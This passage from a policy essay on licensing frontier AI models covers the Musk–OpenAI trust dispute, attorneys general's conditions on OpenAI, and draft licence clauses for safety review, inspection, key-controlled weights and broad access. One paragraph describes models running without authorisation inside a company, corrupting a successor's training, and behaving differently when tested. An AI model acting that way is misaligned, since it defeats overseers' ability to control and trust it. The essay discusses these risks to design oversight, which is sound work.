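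State attorneys general are the main enforcers of charitable purposes. Members of the public usually cannot sue, because charities could otherwise face many lawsuits from people who disagree with them. But attorneys general cannot watch every charity, so courts have let some other people sue. In 1964 the California Supreme Court allowed lawsuits by trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest". In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles, after the university allegedly broke the terms of the gift.

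Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on these cases in January 2026 when she let Musk's claim against OpenAI go to trial. Musk had donated about $38 million. OpenAI argued that he had lost any right to sue because much of the money passed through intermediaries, but she disagreed. Musk still had to prove that his gifts carried specific conditions, which he said were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

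Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company. The UCLA donor was in a stronger position because its gift had written terms, including where the money would go if the university did not meet them.

A charity's licensee can be sued in such a dispute. The court record shows that the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. OpenAI had promised Microsoft that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else, but Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The judge dismissed two of Musk's claims against Microsoft before trial but allowed a third, which alleged that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders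 breach their duties.

### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI could restructure in October 2025 only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, did not object. It first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business but dropped the idea after both offices intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General (2025) set out terms similar to Delaware's in a signed agreement with OpenAI.

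| Subject | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Its control lasts only while it keeps a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | Company directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits | The directors judge what the mission requires |
| Releases | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the risk thresholds | The committee oversees OpenAI and the affiliates it controls |
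| Access | The company must give the nonprofit reasonable use of its models, research and staff without charge | The arrangements must preserve the value of the intellectual property |
| State oversight | The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission | California would have to go to court to stop the change |

The safety committee's power is the most valuable of these for the public because it applies before a release. The committee could probably stop OpenAI from releasing a new model. But the conditions give it no direct power over what Microsoft does with a model it already has, because Microsoft is an investor and licensee, not an affiliate that OpenAI controls.

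The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and Delaware required at least one other nonprofit director to stay off it too. The others can serve on both boards. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did make a serious attempt to use its authority when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, and directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The episode therefore supports much of Weissman's criticism.

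The conditions determine who controls OpenAI but include little about who can use its technology. They do not require it to publish weights, license more than one company or charge affordable prices. The attorneys general could have asked for such terms in exchange for not objecting. Because they did not, the public's access still depends largely on what OpenAI's directors choose.

### Why Musk's lawsuit left the main question open

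Musk filed the lawsuit in August 2024. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took two hours to find, on May 18, 2026, that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so they did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

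Timing was a serious problem for Musk. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, more than five years before he sued, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. His lawyers therefore had to persuade the jury that he discovered the alleged wrong much later.

Musk called the result a technicality, argued that it set a precedent for looting charities, and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No appeal ruling is publicly known. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought an appeal on a time limit could succeed only in rare circumstances. Even if Musk won, the appeals court might only order another trial.

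The verdict shows that a donor who objects to a charity transferring its technology to a company must act soon after learning of the transfer. It does not show that charities can make such transfers freely. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable-trust case, much longer than private plaintiffs usually get. But an attorney general who has formally agreed not to object to a restructuring would find it harder to challenge it later, unless OpenAI had supplied false information or broken its promises.

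### How quickly a right loses its value

All these rights take time to use, and a model may be obsolete before anyone has enforced them.

| Event | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Term of a US patent | 20 years from the application |
| Xtandi march-in petitions | 7 years |
| March-in procedure, without fact-finding or appeals | 9 months |
| Delaware's review of OpenAI | 1 year |
| Musk's lawsuit, from filing to verdict | 21 months |
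| GPT-3, from Microsoft's licence to the original models' retirement | 40 months |
| GPT-4, from launch to its removal from ChatGPT | 25 months |

A developer that expected to lose a march-in dispute over an AI model could still profit from prolonging it if the model's revenue fell quickly. Suppose a drug patent has twelve years left and earns the same amount each year. If march-in takes nine months, about 94% of the patent's remaining revenue is still to come when a competitor receives a licence. If a model's monthly revenue instead halves every six months as better models appear, only 35% of its revenue is still to come after nine months, and 6% after two years.

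An old model can remain useful to researchers who want to study it or to a public service that does not need the latest version. It can also remain dangerous if it helps people cause harm that they could not cause before. But a competitor that received it after two years would probably not put much pressure on the original licensee. To protect competition, a public right would have to cover later versions or take effect without a long proceeding.

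### What a licensee needs after it receives the weights

A company that receives a model's weights needs a continuing supply of computing power, and it needs updates to keep its customers. A manufacturer that can make a drug does not need such updates, because the formula does not go out of date every few months.

A large AI model needs substantial computing hardware even before anyone uses it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Eight advanced AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold one copy, with little room left for users' requests. A service for millions of people would need many such sets of chips. A small university or charity could therefore have every legal right it needed and still lack the computing hardware to offer the model to the public.

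Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI also needed computing power from its licensee, Microsoft, which would build the supercomputer that trained OpenAI's models. A university, by contrast, can usually continue its research without its licensee.

The need for updates gives a licensor leverage over a company, but it also weakens the position of a public body that receives a single copy. The public body's engineers could fix some security flaws and adapt the model to new tasks, but they would need large resources to keep it close to the frontier.

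The federal grant and procurement rules mostly give the government rights in work that already exists. The Genesis contracts go somewhat further by pairing the model with a public computing platform. OpenAI's agreement with California comes closest to providing continuing access, because the company must keep providing the models, tools and staff support that its nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Only OpenAI's nonprofit is entitled to this support, so a hospital, university or foreign government would have to negotiate for it separately.

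## Licence terms for safety oversight and broad benefit

A licensor has the most bargaining power before it hands over a model's weights, so it should settle oversight, access and supply in the licence. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory has trained a frontier model with money from charities and a federal grant. It cannot afford the computers to run the model for the public, so it negotiates a licence with a large cloud company. The licence names an outside reviewer, whose technical staff check safety, and an outside public trustee, which can enforce the terms.

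Two other cloud companies want the model, and the laboratory's donors will cover its costs for two years if the talks fail. These alternatives matter as much as the wording of the licence, as OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft showed.

### Exclusivity with an end date

The company wants to sell the model to hospitals for diagnosing disease. That use needs expensive clinical testing, so the laboratory agrees to limited exclusivity:

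> Only the company may sell the model for diagnosing disease until 12 months after its first sale or 24 months after it receives the weights, whichever comes first. The laboratory may license the model to others for any other use from the first day.

The two time limits follow the original Bayh-Dole cap, with months instead of years. Without the second limit, the company could keep competitors out indefinitely by never launching. A year of exclusive sales is generous if the model's revenue halves every six months, as in the earlier example, because the first year then brings in 75% of its lifetime revenue. A five-year term would cover almost all of it. Fixed dates avoid the trouble that Microsoft and OpenAI had with their AGI clause.

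The company may argue that each update is a new product with its own 12-month exclusive period, so the licence should give updates the same end date as the original. If a later version needs new clinical trials, the laboratory can offer another exclusive period, but it should first invite competitors to bid.

Exclusivity could continue in practice after the end date if no other company can run the model. To prevent this, the laboratory should keep a full copy of the weights, code and instructions. It should also check that a second cloud company can run the model before the exclusive period ends.

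### Approval before each major use

> The company must not put the model to a major new use until the reviewer approves in writing. Major uses include the company's internal use, any version with substantial further training, and any product that lets the model operate other people's computers. The reviewer must decide within 30 days, and a request that gets no answer in that time is refused.

Toronto's insulin committee could block the release of any batch. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board formally had the same power over models, but Microsoft could run GPT-4 without waiting for the board's approval. The laboratory should therefore give the reviewer control of a technical step, such as releasing the key needed to run each new version.

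The clause covers internal use because a model can do serious harm before the public sees it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises testing only the final version shortly before release. A model that works against its developer's intentions might start running without authorisation inside the company, or corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

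The reviewer has no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and good scores may mean only that the model learned to pass the tests during training. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of losing control of AI, makes this point in a 2026 essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

Even people who have seen the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

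The licence should therefore require the company to show that a use is safe. The reviewer could then refuse a use because the evidence was weak, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. To protect the company from an arbitrary refusal, a panel of outside experts could hear an appeal, but the model would stay out of use while the appeal was pending.

At the same rate of decline in revenue, a 30-day delay costs the company about 11% of what the model would have earned. The reviewer can reduce the delay by starting work while the company is still adapting the model.

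### Inspection, and what the company may redact

> The reviewer's staff may see whatever the company's own safety staff may see, without asking first. The company must report a serious incident to the reviewer within three days. It may remove trade secrets, personal data and security details from a published report, but not from the trustee's copy.

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes.

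In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
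| Length | Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring systems | A few models, including at least one internal one, and selected safety evaluations |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
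| Other limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI must formally confirm anything learned from talking to employees, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

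*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes different tasks for OpenAI's other two evaluators. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than assessment.

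A company that cannot veto a report may still be able to redact much of its key evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions.

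METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 offers a partial remedy. METR read the unredacted text and judged the redactions by set criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its reasons were sound. The laboratory's licence could go further and let the trustee overrule a redaction. It could also make each redaction expire after a year, when most commercial secrets about a model have lost their value, unless the company showed that publication would still be dangerous.

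Restricted access is harder to fix later than to prevent at the start. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The sample clause avoids this problem by giving the reviewer full access from the start.

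The reviewer also has to be independent. After Anthropic first promised to let evaluators in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had close social ties to people at AI companies and too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has acknowledged the ties. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access.

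A licence can keep the company from revoking the reviewer's authority, because that authority would come from a contract the company could not end alone. The laboratory could pay the reviewer from royalties. The company could object to individual inspectors on grounds of security or conflict of interest, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, but the trustee would decide on each objection.

### Control of the weights

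> The model runs only on computers that the laboratory has approved, and it needs a new key every 24 hours. Any one of the laboratory, the reviewer and the trustee may withhold the key for three days in an emergency. Any two of them may withhold it for longer if the company breaks a safety term or the model threatens serious harm.

The company would store the weights in encrypted form. Before a chip could load them, it would have to send the laboratory's server cryptographic proof of which software it was running. If the software was an approved version, the server would send a key to a protected part of the chip. The service would stop if the server did not send a new key the next day. Anthropic said it had no such way to shut off its models on the Pentagon's closed networks, and Meta had none for copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

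This protection is imperfect, because the company has the chips in its own buildings and security researchers have broken similar hardware protections. Before delivering the weights, the laboratory should have outsiders test the company's security. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company yet met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

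An attacker who took over the key server could shut down every user at once. Requiring two of the three bodies to agree on a long suspension reduces this risk. It also makes a suspension possible if the laboratory is reluctant to act because it needs the royalties. The company should owe a minimum fee during any suspension it caused, so that the laboratory does not lose its income by enforcing the licence.

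### Copies, modified versions and new owners

> The company may not pass on the weights, or knowingly let anyone use the model's answers to train a competing model. It must repeat the safety tests on any version that it or a customer trains further. If control of the company's AI business or of the laboratory changes, the licence ends after 90 days unless the trustee agrees to continue it.

US agencies already approve each sublicence of a government-owned invention, and OpenAI used a change-of-control clause against Cursor. The testing requirement exists because researchers easily removed Llama 2's safety training.

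Thousands of customers might adapt the model to their own data, producing too many versions for the reviewer to examine individually. The company could test each version automatically and send the reviewer only those that answer dangerous requests more often than the original. The ban on using the model to train competitors is harder to enforce, because a rival can spread its questions across many accounts. The licence should require the company to verify the identity of large customers and report suspicious patterns of use, and it should list any countries or customers the company may not serve.

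The ownership term covers the laboratory because a charity can change its structure too, as OpenAI did when it moved its technology to a for-profit subsidiary. A buyer could avoid an ordinary change-of-control clause by hiring most of a team and licensing its work, so the term should count such deals as a change of control.

### Research and safety testing by outsiders

> The company sets aside 2% of the computing power it uses for the model and gives outside researchers and safety testers chosen by the laboratory free use of it. They may publish after 30 days' notice, and the company will not sue them or close their accounts for good-faith testing.

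NIH obtained easier access for academics to DuPont's mice, and universities often reserve similar research rights in their patent licences. AI developers have mostly granted researchers access at their own discretion. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six developers and found their voluntary programmes inconsistent and often insufficient. Stanford HAI reviewed seven developers and found that none fully protected researchers who tested its models in good faith.

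Free access may also go unused. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines ten programmes that offer academics frontier models or computing power for AI, based on the programmes' public documents as of September 19, 2026. Six came from leading developers and the rest from universities, a consortium and a public agency.

| What the public terms left out | Programmes out of ten |
|---|---|
| Who could apply | 1 |
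| How long access would last | 6 |
| Who would be responsible for use or for added team members | 5 to 7 |
| Any measure of use or research results | 7 |
| A clear route from the award to the intended use without further approval from the university | 8 or 9 |

The ranges reflect two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents. The readings often differed on interpretation, and the last row includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles. Lavinda had expected many hidden entry conditions but found only three across all ten programmes, and the bigger gap came after the award.

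Lavinda's experience shows how an award can stall. A developer had given Lavinda's research team 25 places in a shared workspace, but the university required approval even for free AI tools. Lavinda requested it, received an automatic ticket and had no substantive answer 18 days later. A developer would still have counted the places as awarded. One short case cannot show how common such delays are.

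Lavinda recommends that programmes measure how many awards lead to a first use, how long that takes and whether use continues. The laboratory should require the company to publish these figures. It could also prepare one standard file for universities that covers security, permitted data and liability, and start each researcher's term only when they can log in. Unused computing power could then go to researchers on a waiting list.

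Some studies require direct work on the weights. Researchers could do this work on the company's premises, under the same rules as the reviewer's staff, without removing a copy of the weights.

### Supply for poorer countries

> The company reserves 5% of the computing power it devotes to the model for public services, schools and universities in the listed countries. It charges them no more than half its lowest commercial price for the current version. It may not move this capacity to other customers when demand is high.

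PATH's meningitis vaccine had a fixed price ceiling, but AI prices can fall so quickly that a fixed ceiling could soon be higher than the market price. A ceiling set as a share of the lowest commercial price adjusts automatically. The words "current version" prevent the company from meeting its promise with an outdated model.

If the company runs the model on 20,000 chips, it has to reserve 1,000, which would cost about $26 million a year at $3 per chip per hour. The company should spread this capacity across data centres in at least two countries, because one government can interrupt supply, as India did when it restricted vaccine exports.

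Cheap capacity is of little use to a clinic that lacks a reliable connection or a model that works in the local language. In a foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, argues that a system with an open-source licence can still be out of reach because the data, computers and expertise are elsewhere. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend tying funding and renewal to regular evidence of outcomes. The laboratory could use part of its royalties to train local staff and test the model in local languages. It could also require the company to report how much of the reserved capacity people used.

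International proposals would give countries access to advanced AI through public institutions instead of relying on one company's promise. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced models and distribute them to countries that would otherwise lack them. They warn that distributing the models could also spread dangerous capabilities, and that some countries would lack the infrastructure to benefit.

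Belfield would make access depend on safeguards. An international agency would promote research and benefit-sharing and check each country's rules for frontier AI. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could train models jointly at highly secure sites. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single country.

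The laboratory could adapt these ideas on a small scale by having the company supply one licensed public body in each participating country. That body would choose local users, watch for misuse and accept inspections. Hosted access would usually be enough, and it would avoid the risk of theft that each copy of the weights adds. A strict safeguards test could exclude the poorest countries, which have the fewest regulators. A neighbouring country's body or a regional organisation could serve them until they had a body of their own.

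### Enforcement and amendments

> The trustee is a party to this licence and may enforce every safety and access term. The laboratory and the company may not change, waive or replace those terms without the trustee's written consent. The trustee may give that consent only after 30 days' public notice. The terms also apply to every later model that the laboratory licenses to the company.

In *Ciba-Geigy v. Alza*, only the funding agency could act on the broken manufacturing promise, and it did nothing. The trustee would be able to enforce such promises. It should sign the licence because US courts usually let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended the contract to benefit that outsider, and the parties can often change the terms before the outsider has relied on them.

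A state attorney general could serve as trustee, since that office already supervises charities, but its priorities may change after an election. A specialist charity could give the licence more attention but might run out of money. The laboratory could endow the trustee before signing and name a second body that can act if the trustee ignores a complaint for 60 days. The trustee also needs the unredacted reports. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which has authority over OpenAI but is part of the same organisation.

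Large fines may not survive a legal challenge, because US courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far greater than the likely loss. The trustee would do better with remedies that remove benefits, such as ending exclusivity early, withholding the next model or raising the royalty.

The rule on amendments is a response to Microsoft and OpenAI removing the AGI clause by agreement between themselves. The last sentence prevents the parties from avoiding the old terms by signing a new contract for the next model. The company could still refuse to license later models, so the laboratory should put the same terms in its charter or grant agreements. Otherwise, the laboratory might offer the next company a weaker licence.

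### Where the terms conflict

A suspension can harm the people whom the supply commitment is meant to help. Suppose 300 hospitals use the diagnostic service, and the reviewer finds that the same model will help users design a dangerous virus if they phrase the request in a certain way. Withholding the key would stop both uses. The licence could let the company keep serving the hospitals with an approved version that accepts only scans and a fixed set of questions. If the diagnoses themselves were dangerous, the hospitals would have to stop using the service, so they should keep a second supplier or a procedure that works without AI. Safety should take priority when it conflicts with the supply commitment, but the company should give essential users 14 days' notice unless the danger is immediate.

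Wide access also makes the weights harder to secure, because every outside organisation gives attackers another possible route. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses. The laboratory can match access to need. Most users would send requests over the internet, researchers would have fewer restrictions but leave a record of their work, and only people on the company's premises could examine the weights.

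The terms also reduce the same profits. In the worked example, a sole licensee earned 700 from a success and expected a profit of 40. A 30-day review costs it 11% of its revenue, and reserving 7% of its capacity costs up to 7% of the rest. Together they reduce the 700 to about 580 and the expected profit to 16, so the company would still sign. If each review took 90 days, revenue would fall to about 460, and the company would refuse because it would expect to lose 8. A laboratory that wants strict conditions should therefore pay for a fast reviewer.

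### How the three views would choose

| Term | Exclusivity as an incentive | Many licensees | Exclusivity with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights | Longer, and in any field that needs heavy investment | None; the public pays for clinical tests | Hospitals only, with fixed end dates |
| Suspension | Only for breaches that the licence defines precisely | Easier to accept, because other companies can supply users | Broad, with protection for essential users |
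| Research access | For noncommercial research | For competitors as well | Reserved capacity, with published figures on use |
| Poorer countries | Discounts that the company chooses | Several licensed suppliers | A price ceiling and reserved capacity |
| Enforcement | The laboratory alone | Public agencies, and perhaps users | A named trustee |

Supporters of exclusivity would probably object most to the reviewer's discretion, since investors cannot predict what the reviewer will refuse. Those who favour many licensees would object that the cloud company still controls the hospital market for its most profitable year. But many of them could accept a single holder of the weights for an especially dangerous model if that holder had to serve every qualified customer.

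### What only legislation can do

A licence binds only the parties that sign it. If another laboratory offers a comparable model without a review, the cloud company can choose it and avoid the 11% loss. A law that required the same review of every developer would remove much of this advantage. Belfield suggests that such a law could start with notifying the government about large training runs, then add risk assessments, audits of data centres and finally a regulator's permission before release. Companies that refused to comply could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips.

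Legislators could also set a minimum standard for inspection. Anthropic says that companies which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators, but under a pledge each company still negotiates the details. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilots may satisfy the accord even though they fall short of Altman's earlier promise. Mozilla found in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act required some testing but did not set minimum conditions for it, and that American and British proposals on researchers' access were not binding.

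The cloud company can promise not to sue a researcher who tests its model, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges under computer-crime law. It also cannot use a licence to punish a thief who never signed it, or to make a government customer accept a supplier's limits, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. If the public wants limits on how its own army or police use AI, the legislature has to set them.
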